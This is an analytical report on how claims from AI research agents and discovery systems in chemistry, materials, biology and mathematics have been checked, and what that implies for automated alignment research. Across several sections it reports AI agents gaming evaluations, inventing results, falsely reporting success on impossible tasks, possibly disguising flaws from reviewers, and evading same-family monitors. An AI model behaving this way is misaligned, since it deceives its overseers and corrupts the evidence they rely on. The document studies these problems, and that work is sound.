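Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the 2024 system, running it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to make recommendation software use less energy. It considered twelve ideas and classified all of them as novel, including some well-known techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven led to papers. Four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In one, the system claimed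 that its algorithm was energy-efficient partly because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the flawed results and the unfinished sections. One of its common criticisms was that the experiments used a single small dataset, which Beel and colleagues had chosen. They then gave it ten papers written by people, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine, and the one it accepted had been rejected by the human reviewers. A reviewer that rejects almost everything will be right about a batch of bad papers even if it cannot identify their flaws.

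Seven papers from a 2024 model are too few and too old to estimate how often current agents invent results. But more recent agents still draw conclusions that their data contradict, as in the attempt to replicate the indirect-object circuit. Anyone who wants to rely on a model reviewer should therefore measure how many known errors it finds, because matching past acceptance decisions is a different skill.

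Model judges can also help when they don't make the final decision. Lange and colleagues used three model-based checks to look for different errors in each proposed kernel, with accuracies between 73% and 82% in a small test. They then ran only the most promising kernels on a real chip and used the results to determine which ones worked. Errors by the model could waste time or eliminate a good kernel, but they could not cause a bad kernel to be counted as a success.

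### Claude as researcher, monitor and judge

In the August study's main experiments, Claude models did nearly every job after people had chosen the benchmarks:

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Survey the literature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Invent and test methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Check the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Search the records for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5, with Opus 4.8 reviewing what it flagged |
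| Play the user in the final audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Rate the conversations in that audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

A Claude judge may favour work by other Claude models. This is less of a concern in the small-model experiments, because the agents could not use Claude's writing as training data, so the judge was rating answers from small models made by other companies. It also rated each model before and after training, and general leniency would have affected both ratings. Some of the benchmarks used fixed rules instead of a model judge. The bias is a greater concern in the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, because the audited answers came from Claude. But a general preference for Claude's style would help both the agent's version and the released one, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone.

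Shared blind spots are a more serious worry. Suppose Claude models tend not to notice answers that are literally true but misleading. The researcher would not try to reduce such answers, the code monitor would have no reason to object, and the judge would rate them as honest, so the records would show no sign of the problem.

Chen and colleagues could test for both problems without much work. They could give the audit conversations to human experts and to models from several other developers, without revealing which conversations came from trained models, and compare the ratings with Claude's. This would not uncover failures that the Claude auditor never tried to provoke, which would require new audits by people or other developers' models.

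### OpenAI's count and the mathematicians' count

First Proof is a useful check on developers' judgement because outsiders set the problems and had the answers. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that eleven mathematicians released ten problems on 5 February 2026 and gave everyone a week to try them. The mathematicians had already solved the problems but had not published their solutions.

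OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems. The Sociable quoted the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying at least six of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five on 20 February, after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others convinced the company that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. The outside tally in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* was also five. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to have solved six, though experts disagreed about one.

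OpenAI was therefore wrong about one proof in six, a small error compared with the AI CUDA Engineer's. But its first estimate drew on expert feedback, so it does not show how well the developers could have graded the proofs without it. The estimate also gave no sign that the proof for problem 2 was weaker than the other five.

The number of correct proofs was in doubt, and so was the amount of human help. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to clarify proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of a few attempts. It conceded that this was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Scientific American called the companies' internal efforts opaque and noted that these efforts had done far better than the public models. Outsiders could not tell how much of the difference came from better models and how much from human help.

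The organisers set stricter rules for a second round. Gulf News' *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers* reported that four systems took part. Anonymous experts graded each answer as flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected, according to Harvard FAS. Models have improved so quickly that the scores from either round are a poor guide to what they can do now. The procedure is still worth copying because the people who set the problems knew the answers, the systems could not look them up, and the developers did not mark the results.

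Neither of Anthropic's alignment studies had this separation. In April, for example, two members of the research team also produced the human baseline of 0.23. This matters even if nobody cheated, because an outside team competing for a prize might have tried harder. A better baseline would reduce the agents' lead without changing their own result of 0.97.

### The defence that developers disclosed the problems

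Developers can fairly reply that outsiders know about most of these problems because the developers published them. People who wanted to mislead readers would have left them out. Lenat described H59 and explained that his fleets exploited loopholes. Wen and colleagues listed their agents' shortcuts, Chen and colleagues counted the cheating they found, and Yamada and colleagues reported the error rates that weaken their comparison with human reviewers.

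This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty. A report on a long run should worry a reader more if it lists no reward hacking than if it lists 39 cases, because it may mean nobody looked. But honest developers can only disclose what they have noticed. Sakana had to correct its announced speed-ups after outsiders could not confirm them, and OpenAI gave up its proof for problem 2 after others examined it. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the shortcuts they found, so they may well have missed others.

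### What the safeguards can and cannot do

Each of the main safeguards deals with a different weakness:

| Safeguard | Helps against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated evaluator | Tampering with scores or reading the answers | Gaps in the test itself |
| Hidden test from a new source | Methods that fit only the familiar questions | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Judges from other developers | Favouritism towards a model's own family | Mistakes that most models make |
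| Outside evaluators | Tests and baselines that suit the developer | Systems they cannot get access to |

An isolated evaluator should be a minimum requirement for any agent that can write and run code. H59, the AI CUDA Engineer and the April agents all found ways to raise their scores that their makers had not expected, so developers need to do more than block the tricks they can think of. The August study had an isolated evaluator and hidden tests, which makes its scores more trustworthy than April's. The August study's biggest remaining weakness is that Claude models did all the monitoring and auditing.

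Outside evaluators can supply the other three safeguards themselves, with their own computers, questions and judges. They do not always need much money. Beel and colleagues found the invented numbers in The AI Scientist's papers with $42 in model fees and about 30 hours of work, most of it by an undergraduate. They could do this because Sakana had released the code.

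## Could outsiders check it? How claims fared in chemistry, biology, materials and mathematics

Outsiders have seldom had as much access to a discovery program as Beel and colleagues had to The AI Scientist, though a few recent results are even easier to check. If ease of checking predicts which claims held up, it should also help readers judge claims about automated alignment research.

### Steroids and yeast genes

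Meta-DENDRAL looked for rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, using concepts that its makers supplied. It could not invent new ones. It recovered the accepted rules for two well-understood families of molecules, then produced rules for three related families of steroids that chemists had not worked out. Any laboratory with the steroids and a mass spectrometer could have tested those rules, and nobody appears to have published a refutation in the 50 years since. That is mildly encouraging, but perhaps few people were interested enough in these steroids to run the test.

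There is more evidence to check for the robot scientist Adam. In 2009 Ross King's team gave it a model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and assigned it 13 "orphan" enzymes, which biochemists thought yeast had, although they didn't know which genes encoded them. Adam proposed 20 gene-enzyme pairings and tested each one by comparing the growth of ordinary yeast with that of a strain lacking the gene.

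King's team then searched the literature and found strong evidence for six of the 20 pairings. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. Of the other 14 pairings, 12 had statistically significant support from Adam's experiments, one did not, and one appeared to be wrong. The apparently wrong pairing had the second-best score of all 20. Yeast without the gene did grow differently, but the gene's known function could explain the difference, so the very strong statistical result did not show that Adam's explanation was right.

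Growth is indirect evidence, so the team also purified the proteins made by three of the genes, all of which Adam had proposed for the same enzyme, and tested them by hand. All three worked as Adam had predicted. One of the three was among the six hypotheses that the literature already supported, so two of the 20 hypotheses were both new and directly confirmed. The University of Cambridge (2009) nevertheless announced that manual experiments had confirmed that Adam's hypotheses were "both novel and correct".

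King's team was more careful. It called the new knowledge modest but not trivial and suggested that the result for one enzyme might solve a 50-year-old puzzle. Outsiders had little to correct because the team had used a second method, looked for earlier work and published what it found.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

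VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that doubts emerged within days. Many concerned whether the atoms were arranged in a regular order or at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same set of positions. The calculations behind the predicted compounds instead gave each element its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. If the real crystal is random, it may be a mixture chemists already know. The two arrangements can produce such similar X-ray patterns that it is hard to tell which one the robots made.

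Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all the products, including two more that the A-Lab had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The software had identified a few others correctly, but chemists had already reported them. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new compound must show that it fits the data better than known substances do.

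Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to the first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data. Chemistry World quoted him as accepting that a person could analyse the samples better, but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reported that the official correction came in January 2026, more than two years after publication.

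The correction lowered the count to 36 successes out of 57 targets. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that it also changed what the count means. "New" now means new to the team's prediction platform, and partly disordered versions of a target count as successes. The makers' 36 and the critics' zero therefore partly measure different things.

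The laboratory's weak point in 2023 was identifying what it had made. The automation held up much better. Leeman and colleagues were impressed that robots could do the laborious work and that software could propose sensible recipes. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in 2026 that the laboratory was still running, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

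### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind announced a much larger number of new materials in the same month. Its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and the company listed about 381,000 of them as new and stable. "Stable" here means that, according to calculations, the compound could not lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. The company described the work as an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

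In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and matched each to a known crystal with essentially the same structure, usually by treating similar elements as interchangeable. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than three-quarters of all entries had such matches, ten random entries would all match less than 6% of the time. They also counted more than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, that contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium.

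Another comparison makes GNoME look more original. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 published GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas that chemists had recorded since 1980 and found no matches. Only 3.6% used the same combination of elements as a recorded compound. DeepMind had selected those 5,000 entries by rules it did not fully describe, so the whole list may be less original. Both findings can be right, because GNoME could have put new combinations of elements into familiar arrangements, and whether the result counts as a new material depends on what a chemist wants it for.

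The stability calculations have held up fairly well. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, examined 139,541 entries that DeepMind had recalculated with a second method. The two methods gave different stability results for about 13% of the entries, with rates from 4% in one group of metallic compounds to 31% in one group of oxides. The study compares one calculation with another, so it can't show how many of the crystals would form in a furnace.

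Making the predicted compounds is the real test, and it is slow. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, attempting all 381,000 would take about 300 years. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds from three other databases. Most did not form the predicted structure, and only three formed a structure that was both predicted and new. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper.

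### The AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

In 2025, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested Google's AI co-scientist on a question they had already answered by experiment but not yet published. They study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria much as viruses do. A virus that infects bacteria has a head, which carries its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the target. The cf-PICIs build their own heads but have no tails of their own, and biologists wondered how they got into so many different species. The team had found that cf-PICIs take tails from several kinds of virus.

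*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Google's AI co-scientist on a question that had taken years to resolve and "remained unpublished". The co-scientist proposed the same answer as the researchers. News coverage gave a simpler account, as in Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

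A large part of the answer was already public. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how these elements take tails from viruses, and it had given the co-scientist that paper. The part still secret was that the tails could come from unrelated viruses, which would let the elements enter new species. The researchers had missed this for some time because they thought an element could only take tails from a virus infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell.

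The co-scientist may have succeeded because it did not share the assumption that the tails must come from the same cell, and questioning such assumptions is useful. But taking the last step from a paper that contains most of the answer is much easier than solving the ten-year problem, and one question is little evidence of how often such guesses are right. Laboratory tests of other proposals are more informative. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes drug candidates from the system that reduced scarring in a laboratory model of liver disease.

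### Proofs that a computer can check

Distrusting every announcement because of these cases would have been a bad mistake in late 2026. OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. All three proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that autumn on his blog, in *The Mathocalypse* and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

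VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out for a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products. The minus signs make a short cut possible for the determinant, so a laptop can calculate it almost instantly. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable short cut. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can improve even slightly on the standard approximation unless P = NP.

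Checking a result in Lean involves three steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the same language, with no gaps for an expert reader to fill.
3. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and theorems already proved. It rejects the proof if one step fails.

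An outsider can repeat the third step on another computer without trusting the company or understanding the argument. This is a far stronger check than reading a proof and finding it convincing, which led OpenAI to overcount its First Proof solutions.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose someone defines a "calculation" in a way that accidentally rules out multiplication. The permanent would then have no short calculation, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. A person has to read the definitions to prevent this. It also helps to try proving a known result with them, such as that the determinant has a short calculation, which would be false under the faulty definition. Small conventions matter too. For instance, Lean's standard library sets 1 ÷ 0 equal to 0, so a formula can be true in Lean for cases its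 author meant to exclude.

Reading a statement and its definitions is still much less work than checking a long proof. People also have to confirm that the proof adds no convenient axioms, and Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

Experts still have to judge whether a result is new and important. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. A proof checker could not have established that, and it would not have prevented the embarrassment over GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, because it accepts a correct proof even if somebody published it decades ago.

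### The cases side by side

The table covers these cases and two from earlier sections.

| Claim | Who could check it | Time to correction | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-DENDRAL, 1976: new rules for steroids | Chemists with the steroids and a mass spectrometer | None published, apparently | The rules, though perhaps few people tested them |
| AM, 1976: a route from sets to arithmetic | Hardly anyone, without the code | Eight years from thesis to published critique | The results, with the credit in dispute |
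| Adam, 2009: genes for 13 yeast enzymes | Yeast biologists | None needed, as the makers reported the problems | 12 new hypotheses with support, two of them directly confirmed |
| A-Lab, 2023: 41 new compounds | Crystallographers, from the X-ray data | Days to the first doubts, two years to a correction | 36 by the makers' definition, none by the critics' |
| GNoME, 2023: 381,000 new stable crystals | Anyone could read the list, but few could make the crystals | Four months to a critique, no correction | Most of the stability calculations |
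| GPT-5, 2025: ten Erdős problems solved | Mathematicians who knew the literature | Days | A useful literature search |
| AI co-scientist, 2025: how cf-PICIs spread | The team with the answer, and readers of its 2023 paper | Weeks | A good inference from a large hint |
| VP ≠ VNP and Unique Games, 2026 | Anyone with a computer, plus experts to read the statements | None needed | The theorems |

In most of these cases, errors were corrected quickly when the claims were easy to check, and the age of the program mattered less. Meta-DENDRAL and AM came from the same university and were announced in the same year. Chemists could test Meta-DENDRAL's rules without seeing the program, but AM's main claim was about how it had reached already known results, which nobody could test without the code. More recently, Claude Opus 4.8 did very well on the August study's benchmarks but wrote two papers that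 expert reviewers rejected.

A claim that nobody has corrected deserves more confidence if people had a good chance of finding an error. Let p be the chance a reader gave the claim at first, and d the chance that someone would have found and published an error by now if there was one. Assuming that nobody wrongly "corrects" a true claim:

chance that the claim is true, given no correction = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − d))

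Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be correct, and nobody has published a correction. If outsiders would have caught an error 90% of the time, her confidence should rise to 91%. If they would have caught it only 10% of the time, it should rise to 53%. For a proof in Lean, the chance of catching an error of logic is close to 100% once an outsider has run Lean's kernel. For Meta-DENDRAL's results on steroids, the chance that outsiders would have caught an error may be quite low, even after 50 years.

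### Cases that do not fit

The fact that a claim can be strongly tested is not a sign that it will pass. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe two groups of chemists who used similar approaches to predict compounds, then tested their predictions by trying to make them. One group tried 16 compounds from a single well-understood family, and 15 formed as predicted. The other worked on sulfides and selenides and succeeded with none of its 15. The first group may have done better because chemists have good intuitions about the family it chose.

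Adam is a different kind of exception. Its makers did the important checking themselves and did it well, although the record of self-grading gives good reason to distrust such checks. Their checking seems to have worked because they reported unwelcome results and used a method that did not depend on Adam's own measurements. A company could do the same with an alignment agent, but readers would still have to take its word for what it left out.

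The A-Lab case shows that outsiders can check a claim quickly and still wait years for its correction. They raised doubts within days and by 8 January had posted a preprint with the same title as the later article (2024), but the lab's makers controlled the official record and took two more years to change it. A developer who waited for the official correction would have relied on the original count until then.

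Claims of novelty failed most often, usually because they relied on incomplete lists of what people already knew, as with Adam, the A-Lab and the Erdős announcement. Sceptical human experts can make the same mistake. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds before starting, but a more thorough search later showed that chemists had already reported three of the team's 34 targets and had listed the composition of a fourth. This is a reason to search the literature thoroughly, whether humans or machines did the research.

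### A history made of famous failures

The table overrepresents disputed claims, because critics write about claims that are both prominent and doubtful, and historians remember the arguments. A program that found a useful rule in 1985, which chemists then used without dispute, would probably be missing. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of machine discoveries are false, or to conclude that most such claims fail.

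The sample is also biased in favour of strong checking. Suppose two developers each have a model that attempts 100 proofs and gets ten right. One developer runs every attempt through a proof checker and announces only the ten correct proofs. The other announces the 30 attempts that look convincing, including the ten correct ones, so two-thirds of its announcements are wrong. The models are equally good, but the first developer appears never to make mistakes because nobody sees its other 90 attempts.

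This doesn't matter much to someone deciding whether to believe a particular announcement, since the first developer's announcements are more reliable. But someone who wants to use the same model where no checker exists needs to know about the 90 failures. The 2026 proofs show that AI systems can solve very hard problems, which earlier failures gave some people reason to doubt, but not how often the same systems are wrong when nothing filters their answers.

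A better test of the link between checking and reliability would record claims as developers announce them, note who could check each one, and follow up a few years later. The batches of predicted compounds come closest to this, because the chemists reported every attempt. Without more such evidence, the link rests on eight hand-picked cases and on the reasoning that a claim is more likely to be true if it passes a test that would catch most errors.

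### What to expect in alignment

The fate of claims about automated alignment research will probably depend on what outsiders can access. They can fairly easily check a score on a small open model if the code is released. Anyone who tries should find any problems with baselines, shortcuts or novelty within weeks or months. The cases suggest that a smaller but real result will often remain, as with Sakana's speed-ups and Adam's enzymes.

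A claim about a company's own model is closer to the claims about AM, because outsiders cannot repeat experiments such as the trial on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An error could stand for years, so the lack of a correction is almost no reason to trust the claim. A delayed correction like the A-Lab's would also do more harm in AI, because developers could have used the faulty method on several generations of models before the correction.

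A proof checker such as Lean cannot verify alignment's main claims, because it needs an exact statement and nobody has written one that captures what people mean by an honest or well-intentioned model. An agent could prove theorems useful in alignment, and a checker could confirm them, but people would still have to judge whether the assumptions fit the real model.

The press reaction to the April 2026 study on weak-to-strong supervision is an early example of errors in both directions. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* stressed that the agents had tried to game the evaluation and that the winning method had failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Its full headline added that the results had "vanished in production". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more hopeful in his newsletter. He saw the study as a very early sign that AI research could be automated, and speculated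 about "an entire machine civilization".

Both accounts relied on the same facts, all from Anthropic, and neither included an independent test. The best method recovered 0.94 of the performance gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. On Claude Sonnet 4 it raised performance by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The Decoder's "vanished" is too strong, because Anthropic had tried only one simple way of scoring the production model, and a small trial with no clear effect does not rule one out. Clark reported the failed transfer among his caveats, but it should also have made him more cautious about a machine civilisation.

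Leeman and colleagues posted a detailed critique of the A-Lab's results within six weeks of publication. The April study still appears to have no outside replication after eight months. Crystallographers could work from published X-ray diffraction patterns, which their field had long argued about. Alignment researchers would have to pay for new runs, and newer Claude models may have made the old experiment seem less interesting.

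A laboratory that accepts the April result too easily might rely on the method to supervise a model on which it does nothing, which is the worse mistake if the method replaces other safeguards. A laboratory that dismisses the result because AM and the A-Lab disappointed people might pass up a good method, which is the worse mistake if it only has to run a cheap experiment. It would be reasonable to test the method now on other open models, with an outside team tuning the human baseline, and to hold off relying on it. The earlier cases suggest that the high score on the original chat data will roughly repeat, while the lead over people will shrink.

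## What could show that an alignment result is true?

If an outside team repeated the August study, got the same scores and found no cheating, it would confirm that the agents' methods raise those scores. The team still wouldn't know whether the trained models behave well when people use them, which is what a developer cares about. When critics doubted the A-Lab's compounds, crystallographers could examine the X-ray patterns more closely, because the atoms in a powder have some definite arrangement. Honesty is harder to verify, because researchers can read what a model writes and measure the activity inside it, but they have to infer from these whether it is honest.

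### From a test score to an honest model

In the August work on deception, Chen and colleagues checked in several ways whether a certain training method makes a model honest. Getting from their scores to the claim that it does takes six steps, and each one depends on someone's judgement.

1. The benchmark measures lying. The agents tried to improve scores on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to say something false. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows better, so MASK first asks neutral questions and treats the answers as the model's beliefs. Someone has to judge that this is a fair way to find out what a model believes.
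2. The questions are sound. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were faulty, a random sample of 25, about as many as people inspected, would contain none of the faulty ones 28% of the time.
3. The improvement extends to other lies. The held-out benchmark used new scenarios, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose one that tests the same mechanism, lying under pressure. They treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism. Most people would want an honest model to avoid both, and to avoid misleading them with true statements as well.
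4. The improvement shows up in open conversation. In the Petri audits, deception improved much less than on the benchmarks. Someone has to judge whether Claude's invented scenarios resemble real use, and whether the remaining deception is acceptable.
5. The method works on the model people will use. The gain held on a model 4.5 times as large, which is still small. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks.
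6. The model behaves the same way outside tests. Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. In the runs on larger models, the evaluator rejected methods that made this more common, but it could only count the signs of recognition that it was able to detect.

A reader who is 90% confident of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 53% confident of the whole claim. The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that, after this training, a small model contradicts its own neutral answers less often when someone presses it to.

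Chen and colleagues accept that their tests are only proxies for behaviour in deployment. The blog version of their study says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper version instead contrasts "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" with open-ended human judgement. This is more accurate, because fallible people chose the benchmarks, although they did so before the agents started.

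### How errors could survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that judgements like these could mislead an entire research programme, even if none of its agents is trying to deceive anyone. They start from the fact that nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, deliberately flawed models and measurements of internal activity, and someone then has to decide what the results imply about the powerful model.

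Bowkis and colleagues note that a task can lack clear criteria for success and still be easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't write down the rule they use. Deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model implies about a much more capable one is probably hard to supervise, because experts disagree about it and may share the same mistakes.

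Work that looks routine also involves these judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenarios, interpret ambiguous responses and decide what to report. A developer who delegates only the experiments therefore delegates many small judgements too.

Human researchers make errors of judgement as well, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to find. One reason is that developers train models on human approval. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones. Training on the reviewers' verdicts then cuts the number of papers with obvious flaws from 20 to 2. The agent may have learned to avoid those flaws, or it may have learned to disguise some of them:

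| | Before training | After, if the agent avoids flaws | After, if it disguises five of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with an obvious flaw | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Papers with a subtle flaw | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Flawed papers that reviewers reject | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Flawed papers that pass review | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Reviewers would see rejections fall sharply in both cases and could easily conclude that the agent had improved, but in the last column more bad papers pass than before. The argument gives good reason to expect that reviewers will miss most of the remaining errors. It doesn't establish that there will be more such errors than in human research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that there could be.

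Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the tested model can see the file name, the name reveals the test's purpose. A human researcher would probably not do this, so a human reviewer might not check for it. Later, agents may produce arguments that people cannot follow, or more papers than people have time to read carefully. They may also design their own metrics, and one flawed metric could affect every study that relies on it.

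Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence from developers who gave current models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that models will present unfinished work as finished, but weaker evidence that the errors will go unnoticed, because the developers knew the tasks were impossible and so could recognise every claim of success as false. Nobody has a similar figure for alignment research in which the right answer is unknown, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one directly.

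### When trying it out is unsafe

In most fields, later work corrects errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, it might come too late. If researchers judge a dangerous model to be safe, the developer could release it before anyone finds the mistake.

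*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may poorly predict its effect on patients. Giving the drug to patients tests that effect directly, but could kill them if the drug is harmful.

Griffin compares this with training an AI system to make money. A developer could reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and then for raising the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and risks larger losses, but a reckless developer could make several expensive mistakes and learn from them. In alignment, the most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. The safe alternative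 is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which creates the problem with approval described above.

The contrast is strongest for severe failures in very capable models. Developers learn from milder failures after release. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, by a researcher who works with Anthropic's alignment team, mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was sycophantic. Whether such lessons apply to severe failures depends partly on how suddenly models improve. One reader replied to Griffin that progress had been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, developers may see mild versions of a dangerous failure first, but that would not help with a failure that appears only when a model is capable enough to benefit from it. An AI that deliberately sabotaged its own research would make all the evidence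 less reliable.

### The case for treating alignment as ordinary science

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this work. He divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether an agreed measurement improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what the result means, but they can test an interpretation with more experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it.

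Carlsmith categorizes research by how it can be checked, not by how original it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so he would not count it as conceptual research. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research.

He classes a lot of alignment research as normal science. Experimenters can change one thing in a model's training, run the same conversation a thousand times and measure the model's internal activity each time. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a human brain. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, whereas many alignment experiments run at the speed of a computer.

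He also points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi partly because she doubts the suspect could invent one. If the suspect were much cleverer, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. Reviewers face a similar problem with AI agents, because they know less about how an agent produces its work than about how a colleague does. But they can learn more about an agent through experiments. If an agent trained on easy problems also does well on medium ones, reviewers have some reason to trust it on hard ones that nobody can grade.

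Bowkis and colleagues reply that this kind of evidence is no better than the tests used to collect it. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very accurately, but if those tests measure honesty badly, its predictions will be poor evidence about honesty.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, and that a mistake in one could do far more harm than a failed training run. Bowkis and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria. They mainly disagree about how much alignment research people can check by experiment before they have to rely on it. Carlsmith thinks the research people can check this way may be enough to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best people, and that this system could then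 help with the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues worry that unreliable judgements will already have affected the experiments.

If people choose the benchmarks and agents search for methods, as Chen and colleagues propose, good metrics become the bottleneck. David Africa, an alignment researcher, similarly argues that the hard part has shifted from carrying out the work to turning a vague concern into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the concern.

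*Towards Alignment Auditing* proposes a metric for auditing, a branch of alignment research that investigates models for hidden problems. Its author would judge a new auditing tool by whether it helps an AI agent find more of the problems in a standard set of models. Researchers could then compare tools that are now tested in different ways. One reader objected that great science introduces new concepts, which existing metrics cannot score. The author replied that a real insight should let people solve a problem that others cannot, as atomic physicists showed by building the bomb. That is a good answer for insights that lead to an obvious success, but it is less helpful when researchers disagree about what success would look like. For example, the essay says that a fix for reward hacking that didn't affect sycophancy would be good, but not clearly "real" progress on alignment.

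Another proposal is to ask when people are justified in delegating a task to an AI researcher, instead of trying to verify that it is aligned. Scientists routinely rely on results they have never repeated. To justify delegation, an agent would have to handle cases that its instructions don't cover, behave predictably and accept correction. This is a sensible way to decide what to delegate first, because a laboratory can start with tasks where errors would do little harm. But people can correct an agent only if they notice its errors, so the proposal reduces the need for verification but doesn't remove it.

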